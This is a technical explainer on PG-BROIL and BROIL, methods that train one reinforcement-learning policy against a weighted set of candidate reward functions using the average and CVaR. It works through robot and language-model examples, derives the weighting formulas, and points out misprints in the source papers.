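# Training one policy against many candidate reward functions by re-scoring and reweighting its own rollouts

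## Background: one policy and many possible reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores what happened, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to earn higher scores. Often, though, nobody can write down the right reward function. The designer of a delivery robot may know that it should reach its goal quickly, but not how bad it is to drive through tall grass on the way. When people compare a chatbot's answers two at a time, many different reward functions fit their comparisons.

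One way to deal with this is to keep several candidate reward functions, assign a probability to each, and train a single policy (the rule by which the system acts) against the whole set. The policy acts once, a program scores the recorded run under every candidate, and a weighted combination of the scores determines how the policy changes. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) introduced PG-BROIL in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* and described it as the first method of this kind to scale to continuous states and actions. Researchers working on language models have since taken up the idea. However, training against a distribution of rewards is very often equivalent to training on its average, in which case the extra candidates have no benefit. Most of the theory of these methods concerns when the two differ.

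### Policies, rollouts and the policy gradient

The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of picking action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. Running the policy once produces a rollout $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$, the record of states and actions from start to finish. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next word or word fragment, and a rollout is one complete answer.

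A reward function $r$ assigns a number to each step, and $r(\tau)$ is the total over the rollout. Both the policy and its surroundings involve chance, so the same policy produces different rollouts on different occasions. Training therefore aims at the expected return, the average total over all the rollouts that the policy might produce:

$$J_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[\, r(\tau) \,]$$

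The policy gradient is the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that this average rises fastest. Its simplest form is the REINFORCE formula, which dates from 1992:

$$\nabla_\theta J_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(\tau)\,(g_0 + g_1 + \dots + g_T) \,\big], \qquad \text{where } g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the list of derivatives with respect to each parameter. The term $g_t$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the action taken at step $t$ more probable. The factor $r(\tau)$ scales that move, so a good rollout produces a large step and a rollout with a negative total reward produces a step in the opposite direction. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts, estimated in practice from a batch of recorded ones.

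The logarithm appears when we differentiate expected return, which is the sum over possible rollouts of probability times total reward. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the result is another average over rollouts. In the log-probability of a rollout, the terms for the environment's behaviour do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out, leaving only the terms for the policy's choices.

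Practitioners rarely use the total reward $r(\tau)$ as the multiplier. They replace it with the reward from step $t$ onward, or with the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than the policy's average in that state. Both substitutes reduce the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

The reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, so the algorithm never differentiates it, and the rollouts do not depend on which reward function later scores them. Re-scoring one batch of rollouts can therefore provide a gradient estimate for every candidate reward function. Javed and colleagues point out that $N$ candidates require scoring each rollout $N$ times but collecting no additional rollouts, and collecting rollouts is often the bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

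### Where the candidates come from

The simplest source is a prior, a set of probabilities that a designer writes down or that the system has learned from earlier tasks. For example, the delivery robot's designer might assign a 90% probability to tall grass being harmless.

A second source of candidate reward functions is Bayesian inference from human feedback. The method starts from a prior over the candidates and updates each one's probability according to how probable the observed feedback would be if that candidate were right. The result is the reward posterior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example. A robot is to make office supplies for a woman who values a paperclip at $w$ and a staple at $1 - w$, and its prior over $w$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The woman first makes two items herself while the robot observes.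 She would make two staples if $w$ were below 1/3, one of each item if it were between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it were higher. She makes two staples, so the posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, and every value in that range defines a candidate reward function.

Real problems seldom allow such neat answers, so a sampling program draws, say, $N$ reward functions from the posterior, and each draw becomes a candidate with probability $1/N$. The feedback can be demonstrations of the task, preferences between demonstrations, or a reward function written by a designer, which the inference treats as evidence of what the designer meant rather than as a definitive statement of it. Feedback of any kind tends to leave many reward functions possible. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, note that infinitely many reward functions usually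 fit a given set of demonstrations. They also observe that the stakes vary: a car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, while an unfamiliar floor pattern poses much less risk for a vacuuming robot.

For language models, the candidate reward functions commonly come from an ensemble of several reward models fitted to the same human preferences. The members usually get equal weight by convention rather than as a result of Bayesian inference.

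The candidate reward functions can be wrong before any policy training starts, because inferring them from behaviour requires an assumption about how people turn their goals into actions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews results showing that a wrong assumption almost always produces wrong reward functions. The paper proposes learning the link from examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. Without such examples, the candidates may all err in the same direction, and hedging among them gives little protection if the true reward function resembles none of them.

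### Averaging over candidates is training on one reward

Suppose the candidates are $r_1, \dots, r_N$ with probabilities $P(r_1), \dots, P(r_N)$. The natural objective is the policy's expected return averaged over the candidates. Two lines suffice to show what this amounts to:

$$\sum_{i} P(r_i)\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[\, r_i(\tau)\,] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{i} P(r_i)\, r_i(\tau)\Big]$$

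$$=\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[\,\bar r(\tau)\,], \qquad \text{where } \bar r = \sum_i P(r_i)\, r_i$$

The first line swaps two averages, which is valid because every candidate scores the same rollouts. The second line names the inner sum. For every policy, the average return over the candidates equals the return under the average reward, so the two objectives rank policies identically. Schwarzer and colleagues prove this equality for continuous state spaces and infinitely many candidates, given bounded returns, and trace the version for finite problems to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007.

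In the office-supplies example, the robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. The posterior mean of $w$ is 1/6, so the expected values are 90 × 5/6 = 75 for the staples, 50 for the mixed batch and 15 for the paperclips. The robot does best by making the staples, just as it would if it knew that $w$ was 1/6. The spread of the posterior doesn't affect this choice.

The identity also holds for gradients. Computing a separate policy gradient for each of twenty candidates and averaging them by probability gives exactly the gradient under the average reward, as long as nothing rescales the scores before the update. Adding the penalty that language-model training commonly uses to keep the policy near its starting point doesn't change this, because the penalty is the same under every candidate.

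The distribution can still be useful, since an average over plausible rewards may well be a better reward than one guess from the edge of the range. But the average is still a single reward, and training will optimize the policy for it as strongly as for any other.

However, the proof assumes that the policy cannot find out more about the reward while it acts. In the robot example, before the woman has made anything, $w$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Its mean is 1/2, so the mixed batch is best, with a reward of 50. If the robot could ask for the value of $w$ first, it could choose the best batch for each answer and would get about 67.8 on average. Asking can therefore add up to 17.8, but it adds nothing under the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this case as a problem with a hidden state, in which the right action depends on the robot's current beliefs about the reward.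 PG-BROIL does not make use of such learning because its candidate probabilities are fixed inputs.

If the candidates' probabilities stay fixed, a distribution of rewards changes the training only when the method combines the candidates non-linearly, and it matters where the non-linearity enters. Suppose there are two equally probable candidates, one that gives answer A a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0, and another that does the reverse. The average reward is 1/2 for either answer, so every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 and there is nothing to learn. The next case uses the worse of the two scores instead of the average.

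- In a policy-level combination, the method first averages each candidate's scores over rollouts and then takes the worse result. A policy that always gives A earns 1 under one candidate and 0 under the other, so it gets 0. A policy that gives each answer half the time gets 1/2. Mixing wins.
- In a response-level combination, the method takes the worse score separately for each answer. Both answers get 0, and again every policy is as good as any other.

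The response-level version in effect creates a single new reward function that differs from the average one. The policy-level version does not, because the value of giving answer A more often depends on how often the policy already gives it. A non-linear score can also apply to a set of answers. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when the candidates are equally probable and each accepts one distinct answer, a score with diminishing gains for repeated success has an optimal policy that gives each accepted answer equally often.

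### CVaR and the gray region

PG-BROIL gets its non-linearity from conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure long used in finance. CVaR is the average over the worst share of outcomes, where an outcome is the policy's expected return under one candidate reward. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the share, so at $\alpha = 0.95$ CVaR averages over the worst outcomes that together make up 5 percent of the probability.

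One of the tasks that Javed and colleagues use to test their method makes a good example. A robot has to steer to a goal, and a gray region of uncertain cost lies in the way. It might be grass that is easy to drive over, or grass that hides mud and holes. The five candidates differ only in the bonus $b$ for crossing it:

| Bonus $b$ | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

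For simplicity, we count $b$ once per crossing and assume driving round the region gives a reward of −2 under every candidate. The average bonus is −25 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 20 = +5. A policy trained on the average reward crosses the region, since +5 is greater than −2.

We treat $b$ as a bonus, although the paper's printed reward equation subtracts it and the text beside the equation calls it a penalty. The same passage describes crossing as favourable on average because the mean of $b$ is +5, with some probability of its being highly unfavourable, which makes sense only if $b$ is added. The experiments are also consistent with a bonus, since policies that give the average a high weight drive straight through and policies that give the tail a high weight go round. With the printed sign, a value of 50 would lower the reward and −500 would raise it. Crossing would then lower the reward by 5 on average,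 so the detour would be better by every measure and the task would pose no dilemma.

The paper sets $\alpha = 0.96$ for this task. The worst 4 percent of the probability lies entirely within the −500 candidate, so the CVaR of crossing is −500. At $\alpha = 0.90$, the worst 10 percent is half −500 and half −40, so the CVaR of crossing is −270. The detour earns −2 under all five candidates, so its CVaR is −2 at any $\alpha$. The robot should therefore take the detour at either setting.

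When outcomes come in lumps like these, the usual way to compute CVaR is a formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma} \left( \sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma - X)_+\big] \right)$$

$X$ is the uncertain outcome, $\sigma$ is a trial threshold, and $(\sigma - X)_+$ is the amount by which $X$ falls short of the threshold, or zero if it does not. A higher threshold raises the first term and also the expected shortfall, which the formula then magnifies by $1/(1-\alpha)$. The best trade-off between the two is the CVaR. The expression in brackets is made of straight segments that meet at the possible outcomes, so it is enough to try each outcome as the threshold:

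| Threshold $\sigma$ | Expected shortfall | Value at $\alpha = 0.90$ | Value at $\alpha = 0.96$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 0 | −500 | **−500** |
| −40 | 23 | **−270** | −615 |
| 0 | 27 | **−270** | −675 |
| 40 | 39 | −350 | −935 |
| 50 | 45 | −400 | −1,075 |

The largest entry in each column equals the figure from the direct count. At $\alpha = 0$, the last row would give 50 − 45 = 5, which is the plain average because the worst share then includes everything.

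A simpler textbook definition averages all outcomes at or below the value at risk, the highest threshold that the outcome reaches with probability at least $\alpha$. This works for smooth distributions but fails here. At $\alpha = 0.90$ the value at risk of crossing is 0, but outcomes at or below 0 carry 30 percent of the probability, not 10, and their average is −90. Brown and colleagues use the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for this reason, since a posterior made of samples is always discrete. The example also shows why value at risk alone is a poor guide. It is 0 for crossing and −2 for the detour, which favors crossing, because it doesn't measure how bad the remaining tenth of outcomes is.

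The same conflict appears in the policy gradient. If the robot crosses with probability $p$, and a single parameter controls $p$ through the logistic function, then the gradient under one candidate is $p(1-p)$ times the return from crossing minus the return from going round. Across the five candidates, that difference in return is −498, −38, 2, 42 and 52. Its probability-weighted average is +7, so a policy trained on the average learns to cross. The worst 4 percent contains only the first candidate, so the CVaR gradient is −498 times $p(1-p)$, and a policy trained on CVaR learns to avoid the region.

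In that last step, with $\alpha = 0.96$, the CVaR of crossing depends on a single entry in the designer's table. The four milder candidates could take any other values above −500 without changing it. Optimizing CVaR alone is then equivalent to worst-case optimization, which both BROIL papers reject as too pessimistic. PG-BROIL differs from worst-case optimization in this task because its objective also includes the plain average, with an adjustable weight.

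### Uncertainty about the reward is not luck

CVaR is also used in reinforcement learning to guard against bad luck when the reward function is known. Brown and colleagues distinguish this aleatoric risk, which comes from chance in how events unfold, from epistemic risk, which comes from not knowing which reward is right.

If a second gray region had the same table of five bonuses but drew a fresh value from it at random on each crossing, a single crossing would have the same odds in both regions. Over a thousand crossings, though, a robot would collect roughly 5,000 in the second region, because good and bad draws would offset each other. In the first region, the reward is unknown but the same on every crossing, so there is a 5 percent chance that a thousand crossings will total −500,000.

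Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, address the risk of bad luck when the payoff is known. They take the tail over the worst rollouts and train a risk-sensitive controller for Tetris. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply the same kind of CVaR to a chatbot. For each prompt, the tail consists of the policy's lowest-scoring answers, as scored by one reward model, and the user can choose the degree of caution after training. (Both papers write $\alpha$ for the worst share itself, so their 0.05 corresponds to 0.95 in PG-BROIL.) This guards against rare answers that the reward model scores low, but not against harmful answers that it scores highly, because those never enter the tail.

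PG-BROIL has the opposite weakness. It averages over rollouts under each candidate reward function before it measures tail risk across the candidates, so its risk measure doesn't reflect chance variation between rollouts. A policy that does well on average under every candidate can look safe even if it wrecks the robot in one run out of a hundred.

The two uses also call for different gradients. Tamar and colleagues distinguish problems in which the parameters affect only the payoff from problems in which they also affect the probabilities of the random events. Choosing a portfolio is a problem of the first kind, because an investor's choice generally doesn't move asset prices. Candidate rewards are also of the first kind, because changing the policy doesn't change which reward is right. The CVaR gradient is then the average of the tail candidates' own gradients. Luck in the rollouts is of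 the second kind, because changing the policy changes how often each rollout occurs. In this case, the gradient must subtract the value at risk from each bad rollout's return. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary formula to the worst rollouts without this subtraction can produce an arbitrarily large error.

The two kinds of tail also differ in how much data they use. If the tail is the worst 4 percent of a hundred rollouts, only four rollouts contribute to the update, whereas if it is the worst 4 percent of a distribution over reward functions, all hundred contribute to the gradient of each candidate in the tail. However, finding the candidates in that tail requires using the same rollouts to estimate the expected return under every candidate, and noisy estimates can select the wrong ones.

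## PG-BROIL: how rollouts are re-scored and reweighted

PG-BROIL extends BROIL (Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning), which Brown and colleagues developed a year earlier for problems with finitely many states and known dynamics. Both methods maximize the same objective, but BROIL finds the best policy exactly by linear programming, while PG-BROIL gradually improves a neural network policy using recorded rollouts.

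### The soft-robust objective

Write $R$ for the unknown reward function and $v(\pi, R)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under it. Both methods look for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(\pi,R)\big] \;+\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[v(\pi,R)\big]$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the plain average relative to the CVaR, and $\alpha$ sets how small a tail the CVaR covers. The objective is the average alone at $\lambda = 1$ and the CVaR alone at $\lambda = 0$. Other performance measures can replace $v$, such as baseline regret, which is the policy's return minus a demonstrator's.

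Brown and colleagues argue that neither term is enough by itself. Earlier methods for learning from demonstrations often trained for the worst reward function the demonstrations allowed. A robot trained this way would not cross an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it could be lava, and a car trained only for unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy highway. Worst-case training also ignores how probable each candidate reward function is. Brown and colleagues criticize one such method, Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning, because it can penalize a policy using a reward function that contradicts the demonstrations.

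When the candidates are samples from a posterior, the worst of $N$ samples tends to get worse as $N$ grows, so the degree of caution depends on how long the sampler ran. CVaR at a fixed $\alpha$ converges as $N$ grows, but it still needs enough samples. Twenty independent draws have about a 36 percent chance of missing a candidate with 5 percent probability.

Optimizing only the average fails in the opposite way, by ignoring the tail. In one of the paper's tests, a factory has many machines that pass through four stages of ageing, and at each stage it can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. The policy with the best average never replaces anything. The test used 2,000 reward functions drawn from this prior, with $\alpha = 0.99$. With $\lambda = 0$, the best policy always replaces parts at the last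 stage and does so with some probability at the second and third. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the tail. The policies were scored under the same prior that the optimizer used, so the test confirms that the trade-off exists but provides no evidence about real factories, where the prior may be wrong.

### A linear program over occupancy measures

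BROIL does not search over action probabilities directly, because expected return depends on them in a complicated way: changing an action in one state also changes how often the system reaches other states. It works with the occupancy measure instead, which records how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$u(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}[s_t = s,\, a_t = a]\Big]$$

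The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later visits less weight. The expected return under each candidate reward $r_i$ is now a weighted sum, $v_i = \sum_{s,a} u(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$.

Not every table of numbers $u$ is possible, since a policy cannot visit a state more often than the environment lets it arrive there. The linear program therefore requires, for every state $s'$,

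$$\sum_a u(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, u(s,a), \qquad u \ge 0$$

Here $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving there from $s$ after action $a$. Visits to a state must equal starts there plus discounted arrivals.

The remaining obstacle is the shortfall $(\sigma - v_i)_+$ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which has a kink where $v_i$ equals $\sigma$. A standard trick removes it by adding one extra variable $z_i$ for each candidate:

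$$\max_{u,\,\sigma,\,z}\;\; \lambda \sum_i P(r_i)\, v_i + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i P(r_i)\, z_i\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad z_i \ge \sigma - v_i,\quad z_i \ge 0,\quad \text{and the visit equations above}$$

A larger $z_i$ lowers the objective, so the solver pushes each one down to the exact shortfall. (The standard-form version in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the shortfall term. That must be a misprint, because the solver could then raise the objective without limit by raising $z_i$. The main text has the minus.)

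The policy's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $u(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $u$ over all actions in that state. The solution is a global optimum, and the policy can randomize between actions, as in the factory example.

BROIL's equations require known dynamics and a finite state space. The constraints include every transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, so these values must be known, and each state-action pair needs its own variable. The factory problem has eight such pairs, so with 2,000 shortfalls and one threshold the program has 2,009 variables. A robot whose state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities has infinitely many states. Even a coarse grid with 100 values for each of these four numbers would have 100 million states.

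### From the objective to a policy gradient

Javed and colleagues optimize the same objective without the occupancy measure. Their policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. The environment's probabilities don't appear in the policy gradient, so the algorithm only needs to be able to run the policy.

The average term is easy to differentiate. Its gradient is the probability-weighted sum of the candidates' own gradients, $\sum_i P(r_i) \nabla_\theta v_i$.

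The CVaR term contains an inner maximization over $\sigma$. For a given policy, a search finds the best threshold $\sigma^*$. The derivation then treats $\sigma^*$ as a constant and differentiates the rest. The reasoning behind this step is that at the top of a smooth hill a small sideways shift doesn't change the height, so the movement of the threshold can be ignored. A candidate whose return lies above the threshold has no shortfall and contributes nothing. A candidate at or below it contributes its gradient, magnified by $1/(1-\alpha)$:

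$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \sum_{i} P(r_i)\, \mathbf{1}[v_i \le \sigma^*]\; \nabla_\theta v_i$$

Adding the two terms with their factors $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ gives a single sum, $\sum_i \omega_i \nabla_\theta v_i$, in which each candidate has a reward weight

$$\omega_i = P(r_i)\left(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i \le \sigma^*]\right)$$

Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, had already derived policy gradients that mix the average and CVaR of random costs, and proved that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies. In 2021, Javed and colleagues applied the mixture to the spread across reward functions, without a comparable convergence proof. PG-BROIL also lacks the linear program's guarantee of a global optimum.

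Re-scoring works because the candidates differ only in their rewards. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses a similar tail gradient when the environment's dynamics are uncertain. A policy then has a different occupancy measure in each candidate environment, so the method must estimate each one.

### One update, step by step

The gray-region task shows what the algorithm does with a batch. Suppose that the current policy crosses the region in 40 of 100 rollouts and takes the detour, worth −2, in the other 60. As before, each crossing earns the unknown bonus once. (The numbers here and in the next two subsections are worked out by hand from the paper's prior and formulas and do not appear in the paper.)

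1. The policy acts, and the program records the 100 rollouts.

2. The program scores every rollout under all five candidates and averages. Under the −500 candidate, for instance, the estimated return is 0.4 × (−500) + 0.6 × (−2) = −201.2.

3. The program finds the threshold by trying each of the $N$ estimated returns in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. At $\alpha = 0.96$, the five trial thresholds give −201.2, −247.2, −271.2, −375.2 and −431.2, from the lowest return to the highest. The first is the largest, so $\sigma^* = -201.2$ and only the −500 candidate is in the tail.

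4. The program computes a weight for each step of each rollout:

$$w_t(\tau) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i\, \Phi_t^{(i)}(\tau)$$

Here $\Phi_t^{(i)}$ measures how good the step was under candidate $i$, usually by its advantage.

5. The program changes the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \sum_{t} g_t\, w_t(\tau)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the batch of rollouts and $g_t$ is, as before, the direction that makes the action at step $t$ more probable. It then discards the batch and starts again with the new policy.

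The table gives the reward weights for three values of $\lambda$.

| Bonus $b$ | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Estimated return | −201.2 | −17.2 | −1.2 | 14.8 | 18.8 |
| Reward weight, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Reward weight, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.65 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Reward weight, $\lambda = 0$ | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

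With $\lambda = 1$, the reward weights equal the candidates' probabilities, and the step weight becomes the advantage under the average reward. Crossing gets a step weight of +4.2 and the detour −2.8, so the policy learns to cross. With $\lambda = 0$, the update uses only the candidates under which the current policy does worst. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the −500 candidate still gets so much weight that crossing gets a step weight of about −185 and the detour about +123, so the policy learns to take the detour.

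Returns and exact advantages are linear in the reward, so the step weight is the advantage under one combined reward function, $\sum_i \omega_i r_i$. Every PG-BROIL update is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step on a single reward. The algorithm builds this reward from the current batch and may change it for the next. CVaR over random returns, by contrast, does not decompose into a CVaR for each step, and the usual policy-gradient methods for it need many samples (*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, 2026).

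### How large λ must be for the robot to cross

At $\alpha = 0.96$, crossing has an average of +5 and a CVaR of −500, while the detour earns −2 on both counts. The robot should cross if

$$5\lambda - 500(1-\lambda) > -2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda > \frac{498}{505} \approx 0.986$$

The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the stakes. Setting $\lambda = 0.9$ puts most of the weight on the average, but the remaining tenth falls on the −500 outcome, and a tenth of −500 outweighs any gain in this task. If the penalty for the detour were 250 instead of 2, the robot should cross for any $\lambda$ above about 0.495.

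If the robot crosses with probability $p$, its objective is $-2 + p\,(505\lambda - 498)$. This is linear in $p$, so the best policy is either always to cross or always to go round, except at the switching point, where every $p$ gives the same value.

The −500 candidate is also the worst one for every policy that sometimes crosses, so none of the candidates' weights change during training. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the exact objective is equivalent to a fixed bonus of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−500) = −247.5 for crossing. The distribution of rewards has led to a more cautious reward here, but a designer could get the same policy by writing that number into a single reward function and training with any standard algorithm.

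### The weight of the candidate at the threshold

The 0.65 in the table is not the exact CVaR weight. It comes from the printed formula:

$$0.05 \times \Big(0.5 + \frac{0.5}{0.04}\Big) = 0.05 \times 13 = 0.65$$

The exact gradient gives the −500 candidate a weight of only 0.525. The tail at $\alpha = 0.96$ contains 4 percent of the probability, and this candidate fills all of it, so its share of the tail is 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its weight is half of that share plus half of its ordinary probability of 0.05. The printed formula divides the candidate's entire 5 percent by the 4 percent tail, which gives a share of 1.25 and makes the five weights add up to 1.125 rather than 1.

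The best threshold $\sigma^*$ always equals the policy's return under one of the candidate reward functions. That candidate's shortfall is exactly zero, which is the kink where its slope changes. Treating $\sigma^*$ as a constant causes an error here because the threshold moves with that candidate's return, though it would be harmless if the objective were smooth. The condition $v_i \le \sigma^*$ then counts all of the candidate's probability, although only part of it may belong to the tail.

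In *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, Oliveira (2026) says the simpler textbook definition of CVaR fails for the same reason, because it counts all of the probability at the threshold even when only part of it belongs in the tail. CVaR itself "splits the atom" of probability there, as a Fields Institute talk abstract, *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, puts it.

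The repair is simple. For the candidate at the threshold, the program replaces the indicator's 1 with the fraction of its probability that the tail still needs:

$$\frac{(1-\alpha) - P(v < \sigma^*)}{P(v = \sigma^*)}$$

In the gray-region task this is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, which reduces the tail share from 1.25 to 1. The linear program doesn't have this problem because it maximizes the CVaR formula directly and doesn't use the printed gradient.

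The difference matters very little in this example. Both versions push the policy toward the detour at $\lambda = 0.5$, but the printed one pushes about 25 percent harder. The value of $\lambda$ at which the robot starts to cross moves from 0.986 to 0.989. The difference shrinks further with many samples, because each candidate has only a small probability. With 2,000 equally probable candidates and $\alpha = 0.99$, it is at most 5 percent of the tail weight if the search picks the lowest of any tied thresholds.

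Ties can cause larger errors. Suppose there are twenty equally probable candidates and $\alpha = 0.95$, so the tail holds exactly one candidate. The Rockafellar–Uryasev expression then has the same value at the lowest and second-lowest returns. If the search picks the lowest, the printed weights are exact. If it picks the second lowest, two candidates enter the tail with a share of 1 each. The tail term then has twice its proper weight, and half of that weight is on a candidate that doesn't belong in the tail. Javed and colleagues use twenty posterior samples and $\alpha = 0.95$ in their trash-collecting experiment. They don't specify how their code breaks ties.

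### A smooth alternative

Even with exact weights, CVaR has a drawback for gradient methods. A candidate can move in or out of the tail after a tiny change in the policy, and its weight then jumps. Javed and colleagues therefore also derive a version with the entropic risk measure, which is differentiable everywhere:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X] = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta X}\big]$$

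The paper calls the parameter $\alpha$, but it has a different meaning from the $\alpha$ in CVaR, so $\beta$ is clearer. It ranges over all positive numbers, and larger values mean more caution. The reward weights become

$$\omega_i = P(r_i)\left(\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{-\beta v_i}}{\sum_j P(r_j)\, e^{-\beta v_j}}\right)$$

A candidate gets more weight the worse the policy does under it, but no candidate drops out. The weights always sum to 1, which removes the problem at the threshold. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the average reward, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches pure worst-case training.

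The drawback is that the effect of $\beta$ depends on the units of reward. For a policy that always crosses the gray region, with $\lambda = 0$, the −500 candidate gets a weight of about 0.08 at $\beta = 0.001$ and about 0.91 at $\beta = 0.01$. Multiplying every reward by ten would have the same effect as this change in $\beta$, but would leave the CVaR weights unchanged. The paper accordingly uses different settings for different tasks, with $\beta = 0.001$ for a cart-balancing task and $\beta = 1$ for the trash-collecting robot.

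### The PPO version

The basic algorithm uses each batch for one small step and throws it away. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, gets several steps out of each batch. After the first of these, the policy is no longer quite the one that produced the rollouts, so PPO multiplies each advantage by a probability ratio:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_k}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

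The denominator is the probability of the recorded action under the old policy, with parameters $\theta_k$, and the numerator is its probability under the policy being trained. PPO also removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 within a single batch.

To combine PPO with BROIL, Javed and colleagues put the step weight $w_t$ where PPO has the advantage. For each recorded step, the program maximizes

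$$\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\, w_t,\; g(\epsilon, w_t)\big), \qquad g(\epsilon, w) = \begin{cases} (1+\epsilon)\,w & \text{if } w \ge 0 \\ (1-\epsilon)\,w & \text{if } w < 0 \end{cases}$$

with $\epsilon = 0.2$. In the gray-region batch with $\lambda = 0.5$, the old policy crosses with probability 0.4 and crossing has a negative step weight. The crossing rollouts push this probability down until it reaches 0.32, where the ratio is 0.8. Below that, the second term in the minimum takes over. It doesn't depend on $\theta$, so these rollouts stop pushing. The detour rollouts continue until the detour's probability has risen from 0.6 to 0.72.

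The probability ratios and the reward weights both multiply scores in the same update, but the ratios correct for changes in the policy since the rollouts, while the weights set how much each candidate reward function counts in the objective. Each recorded action has its own ratio, which is the same for every candidate. Each candidate's weight is the same for every action in the batch. If the policy hasn't changed since the rollouts, every ratio is 1, but the reward weights can still be as uneven as 0.65 and 0.025.

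PPO also clips the combined score rather than each candidate's score. If a step scores well under one candidate and badly under another, the sign of the weighted sum determines which side of the clipping applies. Clipping each candidate separately and adding the results would give a different update.

The algorithm computes the threshold and the reward weights once per batch (4,000 environment steps by default in the paper) and holds them fixed through all of PPO's updates on that batch. Fixing the weights for the whole of training would defeat the method, but fixing them for one batch is reasonable as long as the policy doesn't move far, which the clipping is meant to ensure.

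### Why the weights must keep moving

In the gray-region task, the weights could stay fixed because the same candidate was always the worst. But in the two-answer example from the background section, one candidate rewards only A and the other only B, so the worst candidate depends on the policy. If the policy picks A with probability $p$, its expected returns under the two candidates are $p$ and $1-p$, so the worst-case return is highest at $p = 1/2$.

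Training for the worst case reaches this mixture by switching which candidate gets all the weight. When $p$ is above 1/2, the policy does worse under the candidate that rewards B, so that candidate gets all the weight and the update makes B more likely. When $p$ is below 1/2, the candidate that rewards A gets all the weight and the update makes A more likely. The equal mixture is the only point where neither update can improve the worst case.

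Suppose instead that the weights are fixed in advance at their ideal values, 1/2 for each candidate. The weighted reward is then the average reward, under which every policy has the same return. The gradient is zero everywhere, so a policy that starts out picking A nine times in ten will keep doing so. Any other fixed weights are worse because they make one answer better than the other. Training then drives the policy to give that answer every time, and its return under one of the candidates falls to 0.

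Adding the usual penalty for departing from the starting policy breaks the tie under the average reward, but in favor of the starting policy, so it doesn't solve the problem. If the starting policy picked A nine times in ten, the trained policy will too.

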